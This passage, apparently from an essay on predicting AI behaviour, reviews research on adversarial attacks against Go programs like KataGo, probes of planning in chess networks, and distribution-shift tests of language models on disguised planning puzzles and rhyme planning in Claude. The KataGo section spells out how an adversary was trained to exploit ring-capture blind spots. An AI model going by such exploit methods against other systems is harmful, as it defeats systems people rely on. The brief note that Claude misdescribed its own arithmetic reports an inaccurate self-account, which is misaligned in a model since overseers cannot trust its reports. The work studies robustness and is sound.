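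Such a program meets the definition of planning, and its model of how a move changes the position is exact because it consists of the rules. The program learns only how to evaluate positions. Good evaluation lets it search selectively. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a conventional engine, examined 70 million.

Because the search is selective, it can also inherit the network's mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that c is 1, that untried moves start with Q = 0, and that the move the search rates highest has a value of 0.9. If the policy head gives the right move a probability of 0.001, the search first tries that move when 0.001 × √N exceeds about 0.9, which takes roughly 810,000 visits. A program can therefore search thousands of positions without trying the right move.

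### The attack on KataGo

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program of this type that learns only from games against itself and became the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo.

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights. The adversary started from a random network and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searcher would. The researchers changed this so that, on KataGo's turns, the adversary's search drew moves from KataGo's policy head. An untrained adversary would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn little, so they started with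 early, weak versions, moved to stronger ones, then gave the strongest version more and more search.

The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while passing could still change the outcome, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

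In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Another adversary, trained against the protected version of KataGo, steers the game until KataGo has built a large ring-shaped group with some of the adversary's stones inside it. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring, which decides the game. A human player would see the danger and save the group. The table gives the adversary's results when it used 600 visits per move.

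| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search (protected version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (protected version) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rates come from 50 games each and could be off by ten points or so. Even so, more search clearly helped, though it did not solve the problem.

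The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method by studying its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the same method to beat several other leading Go programs.

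### What knowing the planner did not reveal

A forecaster studying KataGo before the attack would have known more about how it worked than anyone knows about most AI systems. The search procedure was public, and the value head estimated KataGo's chance of winning at every move. In the games KataGo lost to the adversary, this estimate was typically above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. KataGo's goal was still to win, but its evaluation was wrong, and nothing in the search procedure indicated which positions it would evaluate incorrectly.

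Wang and colleagues point out that perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so KataGo had to have weak spots somewhere. It had also trained mainly on positions that arise when it plays itself. These facts gave a general warning, but neither suggested that KataGo would have trouble with rings of stones.

Wang and colleagues found the failure by searching KataGo's behaviour, with access only to its network's outputs on chosen positions. Afterwards, they compared the network's internal responses to two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers did not. This may help to explain the weakness, but they knew which positions to compare only because the attack had already succeeded.

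### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against a KataGo with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

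*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had grown to a few tenths of a percent of its games. A new adversary that made larger, more oblong rings won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 network. KataGo would give away two stones as though it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but much less often when it searched more.

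The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the new defender. The final defender beat all the adversaries it had already faced, but the ninth adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A newly trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder. The defender learned to handle each variant but not how to handle such rings in general, although to a person the rings in successive rounds differ only slightly and are about equally easy to handle.

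For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the network's architecture. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, judged the safety of groups by a local method that fails for large ones. A network without this limitation might resist the attack, so they trained a vision transformer, which can relate any part of the board to any other, to the level of top human players. It still lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary adapted to it, so changing the architecture did not fix the problem. They now suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does.

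Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack took much less computing than finding it. In their arms race, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. They therefore think that a Go program might become safe if it trained against enough attacks.

### Whether ratings still predict ordinary play

KataGo's defenders can reply that ring positions arise only when somebody searches for them. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo has too few examples to learn them well, while it explores normal positions decently. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before them. People who predicted from its rating that KataGo would beat them were right.

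The reply is sound for average-case predictions, which concern typical opponents. But a record of ordinary games provides little evidence about worst-case predictions, which concern the opponent who does best against the program. Suppose the weakness came up in one ordinary game in 10,000. A record of 1,000 games would then have about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

Ratings cannot represent this problem because they give each player a single number. Under the standard Elo formula, the adversary, which wins 97% of its games against KataGo, should be rated about 600 points above it. But amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so no set of ratings fits all these results. Wang and colleagues had reason to expect otherwise, since earlier work argued that such cycles should become rare among highly skilled players of games like Go.

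The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes from the human victories that Go programs don't deserve to be called superhuman. Its disagreement with KataGo's defenders is largely about which opponents count. A forecaster also has to decide which opponents to consider, and the answer can change quickly. Finding the ring attack took a research team and a great deal of computing, but a strong player who has read about it can repeat it. A rating predicts a program's results well as long as nobody has a reason to look for its weaknesses.

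The gap also appears in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that closely matched programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them, though this is based on only one such run for each defence. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that an AlphaZero-style program for Nim, in which players take objects from heaps, completely overlooked the best move in some positions.

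### Look-ahead without search in a chess network

Some Go and chess programs have a neural network that can choose a move without tree search. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess server Lichess when used alone. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this network considers future moves internally in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

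Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with a single winning line. They count the player's first move as the 1st, the opponent's reply as the 2nd and the player's next move as the 3rd. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of 1st move should depend on the square where the 3rd move lands.

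To test this, they made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by removing one piece, and chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but only slightly affected a weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations at one square with those from the altered copy. Doing this at the 3rd move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

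They also found a component in layer 12 that often passes information from the square where the 3rd move lands back to the square where the 1st move lands. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted where the 3rd move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

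Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, removed those that the weaker network could solve, and kept only those that Leela solved, which left 22,500 (2.5%). In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The 92% therefore applies to positions where look-ahead was likely and had succeeded. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

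In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces in Leela of moves as far ahead as the 7th, although the probe's accuracy for that move was low. There were also signs that Leela considers more than one line, since disturbing the squares of one line often made it choose the alternative. But the mechanism varied strongly with the type of position. The layer 12 component mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved, and much less in other patterns. Look-ahead in one kind of position is therefore weak evidence that it works in another.

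### When Leela finds the move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested the same network on puzzles it gets wrong. For each layer, they worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped there. In many puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer gave the right move, but the final layers replaced it. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, keeping only those where Leela would play the rest of the winning line correctly once given the first move.

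Leela's look-ahead still worked in the puzzles it failed to solve. Disturbing the 3rd move's landing square had an unusually large effect, as before, and a probe could read the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, Leela's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate.

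Most of the lost solutions were sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play, which works well in most games. They changed the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. They ran this causal test on only one network, and their measures of safety came from the formulas of an old version of Stockfish, which may not match what Leela represents.

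The training objective does not cause the override. Leela's training search, run on the forgotten puzzles, put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The paper's explanation is that such positions most likely never came up in training, so a habit suited to ordinary games carried over to them. With enough tree search, the full engine finds the right move.

Someone who had read Jenner and colleagues' results and then found the same look-ahead in one of these positions would have wrongly predicted that Leela would play the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that identifying an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. An observer of Leela's play could have made a partial forecast from the puzzles it misses, because 57% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

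### Positions that cannot occur in training

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network, which plays without search, to imitate Stockfish's choices in about 528 million positions. They had removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on the kinds of position they had removed and on stranger ones.

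| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks on one side | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's grasp of the rules carried over well, but its judgement carried over much less, so a test that checked only whether moves were legal would have made it look robust. Part of the drop in the last column comes from the positions themselves, since an opening position allows several good moves. The network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten moves 88.8% of the time in Chess960, but only 13.8% of the time with the crowd of knights.

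In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. Against the people and bots on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffled start weakens both sides, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in either game. The measured drop in performance therefore depended on the opponents.

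The last variant, Horde, gives White 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play it because Stockfish's objective is checkmate. Knowing that objective was enough to predict this failure without observing any games. The network, which has no explicit objective, did play Horde, winning 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. It finished last, behind five weakened versions of an engine built for such variants.

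These test positions were fixed in advance, whereas *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an adversary that searches for failures in networks that predict the next move from the moves so far. On each turn, the adversary plays the legal move after which the network is most likely to reply illegally. In another version, it plays the move after which a probe recovers the board least accurately from the network's activations, so internal evidence guides the search for failures.

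## Language models on disguised puzzles and blocked routes

The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues still made mostly legal moves in positions unlike any it had trained on, but the moves were poor. Researchers have run similar tests on language models and on smaller networks of the same type, changing a task's wording or circumstances but not the task itself. A system that works from the task's rules should do about as well after the change.

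### Taxi routes with detours

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers in the same way on taxi directions. They computed routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They never gave the transformers the map. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and another from random walks.

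All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they proposed was legal, and the shortest-route network gave the shortest possible route for 97% of new trips. A probe could predict the taxi's current intersection from this network's activations with 91% accuracy.

But proposing a legal turn can be easy. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions can also allow the same next move and differ only in which moves are legal much later in the game.

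Their test of the implied street map relies on a theorem from the study of formal languages that if two situations differ, some sequence of moves is legal in one and illegal in the other. The test therefore looks at whole continuations of a route, and counts a continuation as accepted if the network gives every step a probability above 1%.

- Same situation. Two different routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. Exactly the same continuations are legal after both, so the network should accept the same ones. The score is how often it does.
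- Different situations. Two routes lead to different situations. The researchers find the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. The score is the share of these that the network accepts after the right route and rejects after the other.

Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The last four columns show the share of trips that were still valid.

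| Training routes | Same situation | Different situations | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, varying traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

A rough calculation suggests that a single detour was probably enough to make the shortest-route network fail on most trips that had one. Its training data held 120 million tokens in 2.9 million routes, or about 38 turns per route. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of trips of that length contain at least one (1 − 0.99^38), and the success rate fell by 30 percentage points.

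A planner with a map would work out a new route from wherever the detour left it. The shortest-route network evidently did something else, although it performed like an excellent planner on ordinary trips. The probe would also have misled a forecaster, because it found the taxi's location in the activations of a network that could not use this information after a wrong turn. The training data were a better basis for prediction, because the shortest-route data contained no taxi that had left its route, whereas the random walks included many odd turns.

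A network trained only on shortest routes has little reason to accept legal but roundabout continuations, which probably accounts for part of its low score on different situations. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the routes of the random-walk network. It contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist, far more than random errors at the same rate would produce. Yet this network coped best with detours. Its faulty map made no practical difference until three-quarters of its turns were detours, and even then 74% of its trips were valid. Its success shows knowledge of the streets more than skill at planning, since it had never had to find a short route.

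The same researchers tested large language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle with three people. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, scoring 21% on the same-situation test.

### Planets without gravity

In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The model predicted planetary positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses is enough to make such predictions. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and also covers problems that Kepler's description does not.

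They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. This should be easy for a network that already represents masses and distances, but its predictions were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity implied by the predictions. They got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and left out distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law.

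Experiments with networks trained on the board game Othello suggest a possible explanation. After further training to report the board, a network often got some squares wrong, but the board it reported frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept what it needed to predict the next move. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks behave as if they rely on task-specific rules of thumb.

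Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the way the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not compute distances. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The transformers then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When they also restricted the network to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces.

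The ellipse-fitter and the force-calculator make similar predictions for an undisturbed planet. But if a spacecraft in orbit briefly fires its engine, its old positions would probably mislead a network that fits a curve to the whole history, while a network that computes forces from the latest positions should predict the new orbit correctly almost at once. Someone who knew only that both networks predicted ordinary orbits well could not tell which to trust. The length of history each network receives, which is part of its design, would be a strong clue.

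### Blocksworld in two wordings

The orbit networks had to learn the rules of their world from examples. In Blocksworld, an old test problem for planning programs, the prompt gives the rules in full. A hand moves blocks on a table one at a time, and it can move a block only if nothing is on top of it.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on this puzzle. In one example, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps. The benchmark also contains disguised versions, which rename the actions, objects and facts with misleading words or random strings. In the table, the red, blue, orange and yellow blocks are labelled a, b, c and d.

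| Step | Plain wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Feast d, c |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Succumb d |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Overcome c, a |

The rules change in the same way. In plain wording, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear and on the table. With invented names, this might become "you can Attack an object only if there is Silence and the object is Royal and Distant". Nothing else has changed, and a conventional planning program would solve both versions equally easily. A person would find the second version tedious but could solve it by following the rules.

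Early language models rarely solved disguised puzzles. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 found the shortest plan in 8 of 600. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain puzzles, which had three to five blocks, but only 5 of the 600 disguised ones when its prompt contained no worked example. No ordinary language model in the study reached 5% on the disguised puzzles.

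GPT-4 was also told how to translate the disguised words back into plain ones. It solved 10% of the disguised puzzles, compared with roughly a third of the plain ones. A model that could both translate and plan should have done about as well on both. So the trouble went beyond unfamiliar words, because GPT-4 did not combine the translation with whatever it did to solve the plain puzzles.

### How reasoning models score

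Reasoning models work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first one Valmeekam and colleagues tested, solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of a version with random strings as names. The random-string version also stated the problem in a different format, so the names may not explain all of that drop. On 110 plain puzzles with 6 to 20 blocks, which need at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, so larger problems lowered its score more than disguise did.

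*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) has since tested newer models on much harder tasks. It used 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of problem, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. The disguised versions replaced all the names with random strings. Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner in the comparison, solved 234 of the 360 tasks in each version, with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

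| Model | Plain | Disguised | Share of plain score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |

On the original benchmark, the gap has closed for at least one small model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without outside help, averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, including disguised Blocksworld and disguised logistics. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same sets, and its score varied widely across them.

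Gemini 3.1 Pro recognises some of the disguised puzzles, but this does not explain its score. Corrêa and colleagues checked its written reasoning and found that in four of the eight kinds of problem it regularly identified the original puzzle from its structure. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from a grid in which something pushes boxes. Yet its total fell by seven tasks both on the four kinds it recognised (from 104 to 97) and on the four it never did (from 141 to 134).

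Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrote far more reasoning on disguised tasks than on plain ones, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the smaller model QwQ-32B typically needs 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised Blocksworld puzzle, much more than for a plain one. A forecaster should therefore expect a model to struggle with disguised tasks when time or tokens are limited, even if it scores very well without such limits.

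### Names, length and planning

A drop in score after renaming could come from misreading the rules or from planning badly. In the newest study, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the names by renaming the facts of Blocksworld a few at a time while keeping every puzzle and its shortest plans the same. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. The model never refused to answer, but as more facts were renamed, more of its plans contained badly formed actions or actions that the rules forbade at that point.

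Debnath and colleagues estimated the length of the shortest plan without solving the puzzle, using an old method that assumes actions never undo anything. The estimates ranked puzzles in nearly the right order (an average correlation of 0.93 on three kinds of problem). But plan length stays the same when the names in a puzzle change, so it cannot predict the resulting fall in the model's score. When they chose between a language model and a conventional planner for each puzzle, data on that model's past successes mattered more than the choice of difficulty measure.

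High scores on Blocksworld are also weaker evidence of planning than they seem. Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from scratch. This always works and takes at most four steps per block, so 10 blocks never need more than 40 steps. The model must keep track of where every block is, which gets harder as the plan grows, but it doesn't have to compare where different moves would lead. In PlanBench's example above, GPT-4 did something similar when it moved the red block to the table unnecessarily and finished in six steps.

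Sokoban, where mistakes can be permanent, is a better test in this respect. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 plain levels and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. On Spanner, which has a repetitive solution, Gemini solved all 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. The tests accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. The disguised tasks show that the best models can follow unfamiliar rules through hundreds of steps, but not how much they search through possible futures as they do so.

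### The useless key

The grid-world agent built on GPT-OSS-20B handled rotated and mirrored grids but sometimes fetched a useless key. In a further test, Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on one of two equally short routes to the goal, and the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

If the agent otherwise had no preference, it would take each route about half the time, so taking the route with the key 67% of the time suggests a moderate pull toward the key. But the researchers do not report how often it took that route when the key was absent, so it may have preferred that side anyway. Its success rate fell only from 75.5% to 71.4% when the key was present. The earlier test, in which fetching the key meant leaving the shortest route, is better evidence that the key distracts the agent.

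Unlike the renamed puzzles, this test kept the names familiar, but one was misleading because the agent's prompt explained that keys could unlock doors. A forecaster who had seen the agent fetch keys only when there was a door would have credited it with a sensible subgoal, and would not have expected it to fetch a key when there was no door.

Hiding part of the grid caused much more serious problems. The agent could see only nearby squares and those it had already seen. It walked back and forth needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it already knew about. Asking for more reasoning did not help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did not seem to walk into walls but made the other two mistakes, and its reasoning usually concerned only the next step. Arghal and colleagues observed this informally and give no success rates.

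### What probes of the agent added

Arghal and colleagues also looked for a map of the grid inside GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a small neural network as a probe to predict, from the model's activations, whether a given square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It classified about 70% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. It placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions but located the walls only roughly.

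The decoded map might explain some of the agent's mistakes, since a wrong move may be sensible if the model represents the goal in the wrong place. Depending on the size of the grid, between 42% and 74% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on that map. But when the goal lies diagonally across an open grid, two of the four possible moves are right, so many wrong moves would count as right even on a map unrelated to the agent's decisions.

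At every grid size, the agent's moves matched the best moves on the real grid at least as often as the best moves on the map decoded from its activations. On the smallest grids the rates were 97.3% and 90.1%, and on the largest they were almost equal. A forecaster would therefore have done slightly better by ignoring the activations and assuming that the agent would take a shortest route.

Another probe was designed to read the agent's next ten moves. It got the next move right in 40% of cases before the model had reasoned and in 54% afterwards. Its accuracy on the next four moves in a row instead fell, from 13% before reasoning to 9% afterwards. Random guessing would get four in a row about 0.4% of the time, but knowing the rough direction of the goal would be enough to beat that. The probes for the Sokoban network read plans much further ahead.

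These results make it plausible that the model represents its surroundings and something like a short plan. The researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the agent's moves changed, and they acknowledge that they have not established a causal link. The probes also did not explain why the key attracted the agent, which was the hardest part of its behaviour to predict.

### Whether the gap closes with capability

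Some people who rely on behavioural evidence would find these results encouraging. They would say that small or early models used superficial patterns, while larger models that reason at length follow the rules whatever the wording, so behaviour in familiar settings is becoming a better guide to behaviour in new ones. Corrêa's figures support this view. Someone who predicted GPT-4.1's score on the disguised tasks from its score on the plain ones would have expected 20 successes, but it had none. The same prediction for Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been wrong by 14 tasks out of 360.

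I think this is right for renamed planning problems. It also means that the early results were a poor basis for claims about language models in general, since the failures of 2023 and 2024 did not predict how models from 2025 onward would perform. But we cannot predict from a model's score on plain tasks alone how well it will do when the tasks are disguised. GPT-5 solved 44 more plain tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its total fell by 53 when the names changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 19.

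Disguise is also only one kind of distribution shift. GPT-5.1-Thinking belongs to the generation of models that did well on renamed puzzles, but it did poorly on a partly hidden grid. Arghal and colleagues suspect that models had not trained on similar problems and that their skill in mathematics and programming did not carry over. If so, some of the progress on puzzles may come from training on more problems of that kind, which enlarges the training distribution without making behaviour outside it more predictable. Developers rarely publish the reasoning text they train on, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether progress comes from such training or from a more general improvement.

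Corrêa and colleagues replaced names with random strings and counted failures. This is a severe test but a fixed one, and no one searched for the most harmful disguise the way Wang and colleagues searched for a weakness in KataGo. A 6% loss under random names is a fair forecast for another set of random names, but a much weaker guide to performance on wording chosen to make the model fail.

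## Looking for plans and hidden aims inside language models

Mechanistic evidence also comes from particular inputs, because researchers study a network's activations while it processes certain prompts. Their findings may not hold for other prompts or networks, so a forecaster who wants to rely on one has to ask which prompts and networks it applies to.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The finished couplet doesn't show whether the model improvised until near the end of the line and then looked for a word that rhymed and made sense, or chose "rabbit" first and wrote toward it.

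To see which it was, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a stand-in for part of the network that approximates the network's computation with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "rabbit". The researchers then traced which features contributed to the model's choice of "rabbit" and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph.

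"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when a model wrote a rhyming couplet, much of the important activity occurred at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

They tested this by changing features in the real model. At each position in turn, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green" from another poem. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. When they suppressed only "rabbit", the model changed the wording before the final word to suit "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. When they activated a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample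 of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, a line about "the peaceful night" became one about "the meadow's verdant green".

Anyone who had read a few of Claude's poems could have predicted that the second line would rhyme. From the features, the researchers could also identify words the line might end on before Claude wrote it, much as the Sokoban probes can be used to predict where a box will go. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Across all topics, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how often it does.

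### One prompt or every prompt

Taufeeque and colleagues, who traced the Sokoban network's planning to its weights, object that such an explanation is valid only for the prompt studied, whereas an explanation in terms of weights covers all inputs. Lindsey and colleagues call their own graphs "local". Each graph takes as given the model's attention pattern, which determines the earlier words that each position draws on, and includes uninterpretable error terms for whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce. The attention pattern and the error terms change from one prompt to the next.

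For example, knowing how the Sokoban kernels work explained what the network did on boards larger than any in its training. But an account of the weights covers every input only if it is complete. The Sokoban account is incomplete, and nobody has even a comparable one for a commercial language model.

A finding from one prompt can still apply to very different ones. To work out 36 + 59, Claude uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active when Claude had to supply the year for a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year became 1998, as their explanation implied. But when they asked Claude how it had worked out the sum, it described carrying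 the 1, and the graph showed a different method.

### Planning and improvising in smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if a representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

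They argue that reading a future word from the activations is not enough to show that a model is planning. A probe could probably predict many future outputs of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting doesn't require a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for rhymes. Even if a probe can decode the coming rhyme at some position in the text, that position is a causally active planning site only if replacing its activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme substantially shifts the output toward the new rhyme.

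The simplest of Hanna and Ameisen's tests looks at the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching such features off made it worse at producing "an".

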